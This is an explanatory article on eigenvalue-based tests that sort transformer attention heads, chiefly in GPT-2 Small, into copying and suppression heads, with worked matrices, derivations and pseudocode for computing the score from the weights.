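# Eigenvalue tests for copying and suppression heads in transformers

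## What an attention head reads and writes

An attention head in a transformer language model carries information from earlier words to the place where the model is predicting the next one. Some heads make the words they attend to more likely to come next, and others make them less likely. An eigenvalue test sorts heads into these two groups using the model's weights, without running the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test in a study of transformers with at most two layers. The test is based on the paper's account of how a single head changes the model's output.

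### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most tokens include the space before the word, so " how" and "how" are different tokens, and rarer words split into several tokens. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to a software library for analyzing such models, "tokenized" becomes " token" and "ized". This matters for copying because a head can attend to one form of a word and raise the model's score for another.

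At every position, the model outputs a logit, which is a single number, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. For example, a constant offset in GPT-2 Small's output adds about 1.3 more to the logit for " John" than to the logit for " Mary". Other things equal, this makes " John" about e^1.3 ≈ 3.7 times as likely as " Mary".

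Between the input token and the logits, the model keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small this vector has 768 entries, a width written d_model. It starts as W_E t, where W_E is the embedding matrix and t is a one-hot vector with a 1 in the token's slot and 0 everywhere else, so W_E t is the token's column of W_E. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position. GPT-2 Small then applies twelve layers, each containing an attention layer and an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. The attention layer and the MLP each compute an output from the stream and add it back.

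The unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into logits. Each row of W_U belongs to one output token, and that token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists these sizes as GPT-2's defaults, along with a setting that makes the embedding and unembedding share one matrix.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting embedding and every component's output. Because W_U is linear, each logit is also a sum with one term per component, ignoring normalisation for now. We can therefore ask what a single head contributes to a logit.

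### Two circuits in one head

GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so L10H7, the best-known suppression head, is head 7 of layer 10. In textbook descriptions of attention, a layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding each product to the residual stream. The heads in a layer are therefore independent and additive, so researchers can test them one at a time.

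Each head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. We write x_j for the residual stream at position j. The head computes its output at position i in three steps.

1. It forms a query W_Q x_i at the current position and a key W_K x_j at position i and each earlier one. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is the attention score. A softmax over positions turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1.
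2. It computes a value W_V x_j at each of those positions. In GPT-2 Small a value has 64 entries, the head's dimension or d_head.
3. It averages the values with the attention weights and multiplies the average by W_O, which brings it back to 768 entries.

The second and third steps collapse into one line:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_O and W_V appear only as a product, and so do W_Q and W_K, because the score before scaling is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Both are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because the factors in each product share an inner dimension of 64. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the same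 two definitions.

The two halves differ in how easy they are to inspect. According to *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, but the value that a head moves is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. Elhage and colleagues address this by expressing the OV circuit in terms of tokens.

### The full OV matrix

If we record a model's attention patterns on a text and then rerun the model on it with those patterns held fixed, the attention weights A_ij are constants. Each head then only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds, so its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. In an attention-only model, which has no MLP layers, all the logits become linear in the input tokens. GPT-2 has MLPs, which are nonlinear, but the direct path from a token's embedding through one head to the logits is still linear.

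For a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues multiply everything out. Ignoring normalisation and constant offsets, and leaving position to the attention pattern, the logits at position i are

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads. The first term is the path on which the current token goes straight to the output. It can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head. The matrix in brackets is the full OV matrix,

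M = W_U W_OV W_E

The matrices in the product W_U W_OV W_E apply from right to left. W_E turns a source token into a vector, W_OV turns that vector into what the head writes, and W_U turns the result into changes in the logits.

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Column j holds the changes to all output logits when the head puts its whole attention on token j, and the entry in row k of that column is the change for token k. The diagonal entry is the effect of the attended token on its own logit. An invented head with a vocabulary of three tokens shows how to read it:

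| | Head attends to "cat" | Head attends to "kitten" | Head attends to "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "cat" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Change in the logit of "kitten" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Change in the logit of "seven" | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Attending to "cat" adds 2 to the logit of "cat" and 1 to that of "kitten". Attending to "seven" lowers the logit of "seven" by 2. If the head puts weight 0.5 on "cat" and 0.25 each on "kitten" and "seven", the columns mix in those proportions, and the logits of "cat", "kitten" and "seven" change by 1.5, 1.25 and −0.5.

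A column does not depend on where in the text the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues show that this can cause a model to make errors. If a head attends back to "keep" and helps to complete both "in mind" and "at bay", it must also give some support to "in bay" and "at mind", because attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last.

M differs from what a head does in GPT-2 Small for two reasons. The first is layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies each time a layer reads the stream and once more before the unembedding. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights and constant offsets. The division rescales the vector by a positive factor that varies with the text, so it changes the size of a head's effect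 on the logits but not its sign.

A more serious limitation is that M follows only the part of the head's input that came from the token embedding. A head in layer 10 also reads the outputs of the ten earlier layers. For this reason, researchers studying GPT-2 Small often replace W_E with the output of the first MLP layer, called the effective embedding.

Anyone who computes M also has to watch the order of multiplication. In the convention of Elhage and colleagues, matrices act on column vectors from the left, so columns are source tokens and rows are output tokens. Much software does the opposite. In TransformerLens weights multiply on the right, and every matrix is the transpose of its counterpart:

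| Matrix | Shape when columns are source tokens | Shape in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × 50,257 | 50,257 × 768 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (one head) | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| W_O (one head) | 768 × 64 | 64 × 768 |
| W_U | 50,257 × 768 | 768 × 50,257 |
| Full OV matrix | W_U W_O W_V W_E | W_E W_V W_O W_U |

A column of the transposed matrix instead shows which source tokens would raise or lower the logit of one given output token. In the three-token example, using that column by mistake would suggest that attending to "cat" adds 2 to the logit of "kitten", when it actually adds 1.

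### Four kinds of head

A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to. After "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues with " John", mainly because three heads in its late layers attend to " John" and raise its logit.

A suppression head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call such heads negative heads, and they use the term copy suppression when the head attends to a token that earlier layers already predict.

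A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. In "The cat sat on the mat", it attends from "sat" to "cat". Yamagiwa and colleagues classify L4H11 of GPT-2 Small as a previous-token head. The label describes only where the head attends and doesn't specify what it writes.

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. These are prefix matching, which means attending to positions whose preceding token equals the current token, and copying, as defined above. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot continue the sequence from knowledge of which words usually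 go together.

An induction head depends on an earlier layer. The embedding of "sat" contains nothing about "cat", so a head at the second "cat" cannot use it to locate the position of "sat". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the mechanism takes two attention layers. A previous-token head in the first layer writes "cat" into the residual stream at the position of "sat", which allows the induction head in the second layer to attend to that position.

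Copying and suppression are thus properties of the OV circuit, so M provides direct evidence about them. A previous-token head is defined by its QK circuit, while an induction head must meet conditions on both circuits. None of these four labels has a sharp boundary. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), most heads in one layer appeared to contribute to previous-token behaviour, many of them weakly. A copying head may also suppress some tokens, as the invented head does with "seven".

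### Eigenvalues as a summary

For a real head, M is too large to read entry by entry. Each head's matrix in GPT-2 Small has 50,257 squared entries, about 2.5 billion, and the model's 144 heads together have more than 360 billion. Elhage and colleagues searched such matrices for their largest entries and found many interesting examples, including a lot of copying, but these examples don't show what a head does overall. To summarize its overall behavior, they used the eigenvalues of M, which the eigenvalue score reduces to one number between −1 and 1.

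Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes its direction. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector v that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that

M v = λ v

for some number λ, the eigenvalue. If λ is 4, the vector comes out four times as long. If λ is −2, it comes out twice as long and pointing the opposite way. The definition needs input and output to be vectors of the same kind, which is why W_V, with 768 numbers going in and 64 coming out, has no eigenvalues. M takes a list of weights on tokens and returns a list of changes to the logits of those same tokens, so here the comparison makes sense.

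The three-token head has three eigenvalues. M maps the vector (1, 1, 0), which puts equal weight on "cat" and "kitten", to (4, 4, 0), so 4 is an eigenvalue. M leaves (2, −1, 0) unchanged, so 1 is an eigenvalue. M maps (0, 0, 1), which is "seven" alone, to (0, 0, −2), so the third eigenvalue is −2.

Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. Suppose a head has only two tokens, and attending to the first raises the second's logit by 1, while attending to the second lowers the first's logit by 1. The head's matrix rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so no real vector keeps its direction, and the eigenvalues are i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix always come in pairs a + bi and a − bi, so their imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

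A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so the software's matrix layout does not affect them, but it does affect the eigenvectors. Transposing the three-token matrix changes the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 4 from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), so anyone who wants to know which tokens contribute to an eigenvalue has to check the layout first.

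## What the sign of an eigenvalue says about a head

An eigenvector of M is a weighted set of tokens, and attending to that set changes the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. Attending to the set raises those logits if the eigenvalue λ is a positive real number and lowers them if λ is negative. Elhage and colleagues built their test on this observation. They picture the set as a group of related tokens that raise one another's logits. The group may be as broad as all plural words, or as narrow as the variants of one word with and without a capital or a space.

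### Negative and complex eigenvalues

A trained model can come close to pure suppression. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. The model reads vectors of 40 numbers instead of tokens. In its last layer, the OV circuit of every head looks like a negative identity matrix, so each head adds roughly the negative of whatever it attends to. They also measured how each head's output lines up with the correct next term, and found that the first layer's heads pushed towards it while the last layer's heads pushed away from it. They hypothesize that the first layer overshoots and the last layer corrects the excess.

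Negative eigenvalues can also have a use that doesn't involve the logits directly. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose W_OV, without the embedding and unembedding, has large negative eigenvalues. They suggest that these heads may be deleting information that earlier layers wrote, since adding the negative of a vector to the residual stream removes that vector.

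A complex pair a ± bi involves two sets of tokens. The eigenvector is complex too, and its real and imaginary parts are two ordinary vectors, u and w. Separating the real and imaginary parts of M v = (a + bi) v gives

M u = a u − b w

M w = b u + a w

The number a measures how much each set raises itself, and b measures how much each set feeds into the other. If a is zero, M turns each set entirely into the other, up to a sign. If a is negative, each set also lowers itself.

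Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, interprets complex pairs in this way. The model has one layer and two heads, and must read a sequence such as "John Mary Mary" and output the name that occurs only once. One head's OV circuit amplifies the names the head attends to without rotating or inverting them. In the other head, half of the eigenvalues are real and positive, and half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari takes this to mean that the second head copies a name along some directions and lowers the other name's logits along different ones. Projecting the heads' outputs onto the name embeddings supports this reading, because the first head's output lies closest to the sum of the two names' embeddings and the second head's to their difference.

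### Why an eigenvector contrasts two groups of tokens

An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, although so far we have treated v as a single set of tokens. For example, a hypothetical head could act on just four tokens, " he", " him", " she" and " her". Attending to " he" or " him" adds 1 to the logits of both and subtracts 1 from those of " she" and " her". Attending to " she" or " her" does the reverse. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, and the other three eigenvalues are zero.

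When an eigenvector v has positive entries for one group of tokens and negative entries for another, a positive eigenvalue means that tokens in each group raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other. Elhage and colleagues expect groups such as male and female words, or singular and plural words. It doesn't matter which group has the positive entries, because −v is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Attention cannot be negative, but a head can attend more to " he" and less to " she", and because M is linear, that difference changes the logits.

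Eigenvectors normally have both positive and negative entries. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and at most one of them can have only positive entries, because two vectors with all-positive entries have a positive dot product. M is generally not symmetric, but centring, which the next section describes, makes the entries of every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue sum to zero, so each of these eigenvectors must have entries of both signs.

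The four-token head also shows that a head can have a positive eigenvalue without copying individual tokens, since attending to " he" raises " he" and " him" equally. In models slightly larger than the ones they analyzed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. They consider this copying in a meaningful sense, and say they found it hard to pin down exactly what should count as a copying matrix.

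### The eigenvalue score and the trace

A single head can have positive, negative and complex eigenvalues at once, as the LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* points out when it introduces a "copying score". The eigenvalue score combines them into one number:

s = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

For a complex eigenvalue, |a + bi| is its magnitude, √(a² + b²). The magnitude of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the magnitudes, so s lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 when every non-zero eigenvalue is real and positive, and −1 when every one is real and negative. A complex pair adds 2a to the numerator and a larger number, 2√(a² + b²), to the denominator, so a head whose eigenvalues mostly represent rotations scores near zero. If all the eigenvalues are zero, the score is undefined.

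The numerator is real, since the imaginary parts of complex pairs cancel, and it equals the trace of M, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a two-token matrix with rows (e, f) and (g, h), the eigenvalues are the solutions of

λ² − (e + h) λ + (eh − fg) = 0

and the two solutions of such an equation add up to e + h, which is the trace. The same identity holds for a square matrix of any size.

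The numerator of the score is therefore the sum of each token's effect on its own logit. In the three-token head of the previous section, the diagonal entries 2, 3 and −2 add up to 3, and so do the eigenvalues 4, 1 and −2. The magnitudes of the eigenvalues add up to 7, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

The sign of s is therefore the sign of the average effect that a token has on itself. Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". The average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so a token that almost never appears in text counts as much as " the".

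The off-diagonal entries, which are the effects of tokens on other tokens, do not affect the numerator. They can change the eigenvalues and hence the denominator, so they can affect how far the score is from zero but not its sign. McDougall and colleagues use a stricter criterion for suppression that uses the off-diagonal entries directly. If a head suppresses the tokens it attends to, they expect each diagonal entry to be the most negative number in its column. A negative trace requires only that the diagonal entries have a negative sum.

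### Four matrices worked by hand

Four small matrices show how the score behaves. I stands for the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Matrix | Effect of attending to a token | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2I | Adds 2 to its own logit | All 2 | 1 |
| −2I | Subtracts 2 from its own logit | All −2 | −1 |
| Cyclic shift of three tokens | Adds 1 to the logit of the next token in the cycle | 1, −0.5 + 0.87i, −0.5 − 0.87i | 0 |
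| [[1, 3], [3, 1]] | Adds 1 to its own logit and 3 to the other token's | 4, −2 | 0.33 |

For 2I and −2I, every vector is an eigenvector, because the matrix multiplies everything by the same number.

In the cyclic shift, attending to the first token raises the second token's logit, attending to the second raises the third's, and attending to the third raises the first's. Applying the matrix three times returns every token to itself, so each eigenvalue must satisfy λ³ = 1. The three solutions are 1 and the complex pair in the table. Their sum is the matrix's trace, which is zero because no token affects its own logit. Each has magnitude 1, so the score is 0/3 = 0. This head has a strong, regular effect on the logits, but it neither copies nor suppresses.

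The last matrix gives the equation λ² − 2λ − 8 = 0, with solutions 4 and −2. The score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.33, which looks like moderate copying. Each token raises its own logit by 1 but raises the other token's logit by 3. If the two tokens start out equally likely and the head puts all its attention on the first, the first token's probability falls from 50% to about 12%. The score is positive because of the eigenvalue 4, but its eigenvector, (1, 1), raises both logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the difference between the two logits affects the prediction, and this corresponds to the eigenvector (1, −1), whose eigenvalue is −2. The scores in the table are for the uncentred matrices; centring would change the last two scores.

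### Why the score is not a fraction of eigenvalues

Some papers describe s as a fraction. Olsson and colleagues call it a measure of what fraction of the eigenvalues are positive rather than negative. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on hallucination in models that answer from retrieved documents, describes the original test as one of the "proportion of positive eigenvalues". Adhikari labels the formula for s "the fraction of positive eigenvalues" but reports values of −0.65 and −0.06, although a fraction of eigenvalues cannot be negative.

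If all the eigenvalues are real, a simple conversion exists. Let P be the sum of the positive eigenvalues and N the sum of the magnitudes of the negative ones. Then s = (P − N)/(P + N), and the positive share of the total magnitude is

p = P/(P + N) = (1 + s)/2

A score of −0.65 means p = 0.175, so positive eigenvalues would make up 17.5% of the total magnitude. At a score of zero, they would make up half.

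This share weights eigenvalues by size rather than counting them. A matrix with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 has a score of 7/13, or about 0.54, and a positive share of about 77%, although only one of its four eigenvalues is positive. *ReDeEP* uses the trace instead of the eigenvalues to save computation, and takes a positive trace to suggest that positive eigenvalues outnumber negative ones. In this example the trace is 7, but most of the eigenvalues are negative.

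Complex eigenvalues make the conversion inexact. Adhikari's two negative scores come from QK circuits, and both heads have complex eigenvalues. For the head with a score of −0.06, Adhikari lists a real eigenvalue of about −5.2 and the pair 2.3 ± 1.6i. Each member of the pair has a magnitude of about 2.8, which gives

s ≈ (−5.2 + 2.3 + 2.3)/(5.2 + 2.8 + 2.8) ≈ −0.06

The conversion would give a positive share of 0.47, but the eigenvalues with positive real parts hold 5.6 of the total magnitude of 10.8, a share of 0.52. Likewise, 0.175 is the positive share that the other head's score would correspond to if all its eigenvalues were real.

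### At most 64 eigenvalues, and no information about size

In GPT-2 Small, M has 50,257 eigenvalues, one for each token in the vocabulary, but at most 64 of them are non-zero. Because W_OV has rank at most 64, M's outputs lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. An eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is a multiple of its own output, so it lies in that space too. The zero eigenvalues add nothing to either sum in the score.

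A head in GPT-2 Small has only 64 directions for the whole vocabulary, so it cannot be an exact copier like 2I, which would need 50,257 non-zero eigenvalues. It has to treat many tokens alike. This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw in one-layer models, where attending to a token raised the probability of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The model that Bhargav and Gu trained does not have this limit, because its vectors have 40 entries and its heads have dimension 64.

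The score also does not depend on the overall size of M. Multiplying M by 0.001 multiplies every eigenvalue by 0.001, and the factor cancels. Layer normalisation therefore cannot change the score when it divides by a positive number. However, a head with a negligible effect on the logits can score 1, the same as the most influential copying head in the model. Ranking heads by score ranks them by how consistently they copy. The trace does depend on the size of M, so reporting it next to the score shows whether a head's average effect on the attended token is large enough to matter.

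### What a head with random weights scores

To judge a head's score, we need to know what it would get by chance. Elhage and colleagues compare M to a Ginibre matrix, a square matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. In *Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles II*, Byun and Forrester (2023) show that the probability density of a real Ginibre matrix G is proportional to exp(−Tr(GᵀG)/2). Replacing G with −G leaves this density unchanged and reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so the distribution of eigenvalues is symmetric about zero and the average score is zero.

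The eigenvalues of a large N × N Ginibre matrix whose entries have variance 1 fill a disc of radius √N around zero, with roughly even density. Most are not real. For N = 64, Byun and Forrester's formula gives an expected number of real eigenvalues of about 7. According to *Around the circular law* (2011), the real ones spread evenly over an interval symmetric about zero.

We can estimate the score of a random 64 × 64 matrix from the disc. The trace is a sum of 64 independent entries, so its standard deviation is √64 = 8. Points in a disc are on average two thirds of the radius from the centre, which is about 5.3 here, so the magnitudes of the eigenvalues sum to about 341. The standard deviation of the score is then about 8/341, or 0.02. *Eigenvalue collisions for periodic matrix families associated with Ginibre matrices* (2025) notes that the disc has the same shape for any independent entries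 with mean zero and the same finite variance, not only Gaussian ones.

An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, and the eigenvalues of a product are distributed somewhat differently from those of a single matrix. *Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles I* (2022) covers products of square complex Gaussian matrices, whose eigenvalues still fill a disc but crowd towards its centre. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (Simm, 2017) finds a matching pattern for the real eigenvalues of products of real matrices. As the number of factors grows, the probability that all the eigenvalues of such a product are real approaches one. *Real eigenvalue statistics for products of asymmetric real Gaussian matrices* (Forrester and Ipsen, 2016) extends this result with exact formulas for finite products.

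The symmetry still holds, because reversing the sign of W_O alone reverses the sign of M, and W_O and −W_O are equally likely at initialisation. The spread also stays small. Repeating the estimate above for a product of two random 64 × 64 matrices gives a standard deviation of about 0.03. In their own models, Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of randomly initialised OV circuits appeared to follow the Ginibre distribution.

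By this estimate, a score of 0.33 in a trained head is more than ten standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Copying is a likely explanation but not the only one, since the matrix [[1, 3], [3, 1]] has the same score and makes the attended token less likely. Elhage and colleagues regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, partly because some tokens can lower their own logits even when all of a matrix's eigenvalues are positive.

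## Computing the eigenvalue score from the weights

Computing the eigenvalue score of every head in GPT-2 Small takes a few seconds. Most of the code prepares the weights, and this preparation can change a head's score, including its sign. In the pseudocode below, columns correspond to source tokens. `g_layer` holds the learned scaling factors, or gains, of the layer normalisation before the head's layer, and `g_final` holds the gains of the final layer normalisation, before the unembedding.

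```
U = W_U @ diag(g_final)               # 1. fold in the final gains
U = U - (mean of each row of U)
U = U - (mean of each column of U)    # 2. centre over the vocabulary
E = W_E, or the effective embedding   # 3. one column per token
K = E @ U                             # 4. 768 x 768, once for all heads

for each head:
    V = W_V @ diag(g_layer)           # 1. fold in this layer's gains
    V = V - (mean of each row of V)
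    S = V @ K @ W_O                   # 4. 64 x 64
    eigs = eigenvalues(S)             # 5. complex numbers
    score = real(sum(eigs)) / sum(abs(eigs))
```

### Step 1: folding in layer normalisation

Write σ for the standard deviation of the vector x that a head reads, and g and b for the learned gains and offsets of its layer normalisation. Let J be a matrix of ones, so that C = I − J/768 subtracts the mean from a vector of 768 entries. The head's value is then

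W_V LN(x) = (1/σ) W_V diag(g) C x + W_V b

Both diag(g) and C are fixed matrices, so we can multiply them into W_V once. In code, we multiply each column of W_V by its gain, then subtract each row's mean from that row. The term W_V b is the same for every token, so it does not affect M. We can fold the final layer normalisation into W_U in the same way.

The remaining factor, 1/σ, is positive and varies by position. If it were the same for all tokens, it would cancel out of the score. Instead, it multiplies each column of M by a different positive number. This preserves the sign of every entry and the ranking within each column, but it can change the sign of the trace, which sums entries from different columns.

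Suppose attending to token A raises A's logit by 3, attending to token B lowers B's logit by 2, and the head has no other effects. The score is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. If B's vector is half as long as A's, normalisation doubles B's column relative to A's, and the score becomes (3 − 4)/(3 + 4), or about −0.14.

For heads in the first layer, Elhage and colleagues note that we can normalise every column of W_E beforehand and then ignore the normalisation. This is exact in their models, which keep position out of the residual stream, and approximate in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to the embedding. In later layers, σ depends on everything the earlier layers wrote, so a token has no single σ. A reasonable check is to scale all the columns of E to the same length and recompute the score. McDougall and colleagues scale the inputs to a head's QK circuit this way, setting each to length √768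 to imitate layer normalisation. If the score changes sign, the head's classification depends on the lengths of the token vectors.

### Step 2: centring the unembedding

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it can change the eigenvalues of M. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and two possible heads, M = I and M = I − 3J, where J is now the 2 × 2 matrix of ones:

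| | M = I | M = I − 3J |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[−2, −3], [−3, −2]] |
| Eigenvalues | 1, 1 | 1, −5 |
| Score | 1 | −0.67 |
| Score after centring | 1 | 1 |

The second head does the same as the first but also lowers both logits by 3, whichever token it attends to. Replacing one head with the other doesn't change the model's predictions, yet the first looks like a perfect copier and the second like a suppression head.

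Centring removes the difference by subtracting each column's mean from that column of M. Both matrices become [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. In practice we subtract each column's mean over the vocabulary from that column of W_U, which centres M for every head at once. The code also needs the separate subtraction in step 1, which averages over the 768 entries of the residual stream.

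Centring also makes the trace more useful. Each diagonal entry becomes the change in the attended token's logit minus the average change over all tokens. A positive trace therefore means that, on average over the vocabulary, attending to a token raises its logit more than it raises the average logit.

The matrix [[1, 3], [3, 1]] from the previous section shows why centring matters. Its uncentred score is 0.33, although attending to a token makes that token less likely. After centring, its eigenvalues are −2 and 0 and its score is −1, which agrees with its effect on the probabilities. Centring also changes the score of the cyclic shift of three tokens from 0 to −0.5, because raising one token's logit lowers the other two relative to the average. A cyclic shift of n tokens has a centred score of −1/(n − 1), which is practically zero for a realistic vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

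### Step 3: choosing the input vectors

Each column of the matrix E holds the vector that represents one token in the head's input. W_E is the obvious choice for E, but in GPT-2 Small it also serves as the unembedding, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that this may change how the model learns certain tasks. They cite earlier work on the model in which later components relied more on the output of the first MLP layer than on the embedding.

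They tested this by deleting W_E from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer added its output. On 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers therefore seem not to need the original embedding.

We compute the effective embedding by passing each token's embedding through the first MLP layer, including its layer normalisation. We switch off the first attention layer so that no other token can affect the result. The procedure takes one small computation for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and requires no input text. The MLP's nonlinearity does not affect the test, because a head still averages the resulting vectors linearly. Heads in the first layer run before this MLP, so for them we use W_E and compute a separate K.

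The deletion experiment is better evidence against using W_E than for using the effective embedding. It left the first attention layer running, so the MLP output that later layers received also contained information about other tokens. The effective embedding leaves out that information, along with everything that later layers add. Computing the score with both inputs shows whether a head's classification depends on which one is used.

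### Step 4: reducing M to a 64 by 64 matrix

At four bytes per entry, M takes up about 10 GB, but we never need to build it. With A = W_U W_O, which has 64 columns, and B = W_V W_E, which has 64 rows, M is the product AB. The reversed product BA is the 64 × 64 matrix

W_V W_E W_U W_O

and it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as M.

To see why, suppose that BA v = λ v, with v and λ both non-zero. Multiplying both sides by A gives

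AB (A v) = λ (A v)

so λ is also an eigenvalue of AB, with eigenvector A v. This vector cannot be zero, because then BA v would be zero too. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that every non-zero eigenvalue of AB is an eigenvalue of BA. Each also occurs equally often in both, because the traces of (AB)^k and (BA)^k are equal for every power k, and these traces determine how often each non-zero eigenvalue occurs.

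For example, take a head with dimension 1 and a vocabulary of two tokens. Let A be the column (1, 2) and B the row (4, −1). Then AB is [[4, −1], [8, −2]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0, and BA is the single number 1 × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 2.

The product W_E W_U in the middle of the small matrix's formula is the same for every head, so we compute it once for the whole model. It is the 768 × 768 matrix K in the pseudocode. Each head then needs only two small multiplications and the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix. We can recover the token weights of a particular eigenvector by multiplying the small matrix's corresponding eigenvector v by A.

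By the same identity, we don't need to centre W_E over the vocabulary as well. Let P be the matrix that subtracts the mean over all tokens. Centring both sides gives PMP, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as PPM. Subtracting the mean twice is the same as subtracting it once, so PPM equals PM, the matrix we already have. The centred score is therefore also unaffected by any vector that a head adds to the logits regardless of which token it attends to.

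#### The Frobenius norm does not allow the swap

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the two-token example, AB has a norm of √85, or about 9.2, and BA has a norm of 2.

Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in the library they wrote for the 2021 paper, and disclosed it in a correction. They wanted to measure how strongly a second-layer head's keys depend on what a first-layer head writes, which they call K-composition. For this they needed the norm of

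W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V

where W_Q and W_K belong to the second-layer head and W_O and W_V to the first-layer head. To save time, the library moved factors from one end of the product to the other, as it did for eigenvalues, and computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O. They suggest that the programmer may have applied the eigenvalue identity to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm.

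The bug affected one diagram, which showed less composition between heads than the model contains. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper's eigenvalue results did not depend on the faulty calculation.

### Step 5: the score and the spectrum

The eigenvalue routine returns 64 complex numbers. Taking the real part of their sum removes the small imaginary remainder that rounding leaves. The result should equal the trace of S, so comparing the two is a quick check on the code.

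The eigenvalues are also worth plotting, with the real part on the horizontal axis and the imaginary part on the vertical. A copying head's eigenvalues lie along the positive half of the horizontal axis, and a suppression head's lie along the negative half. A head with random weights has eigenvalues scattered around zero.

Heads with the same score can have very different eigenvalue plots. A score of 0.54 can come from one large positive eigenvalue and several small negative ones, as in the earlier example (10, −1, −1, −1), or from 64 complex eigenvalues whose real parts are all positive and moderately large relative to their magnitudes. The first head copies along one direction and suppresses along the others, so its score depends heavily on the one positive eigenvalue.

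### Eigenvalues of W_OV alone

Some researchers compute the score from W_OV, without the embedding or unembedding. Swapping the factors of W_OV reduces the computation to the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O. This version needs no choice of input vectors. It measures whether a head writes back the vectors it reads, whatever they represent, while the score from M measures the head's effect on tokens.

TransformerLens's main demo notebook computes both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The scores are highly but not perfectly correlated, and Neel Nanda, who wrote the notebook, says he does not know how to interpret the few heads for which they diverge.

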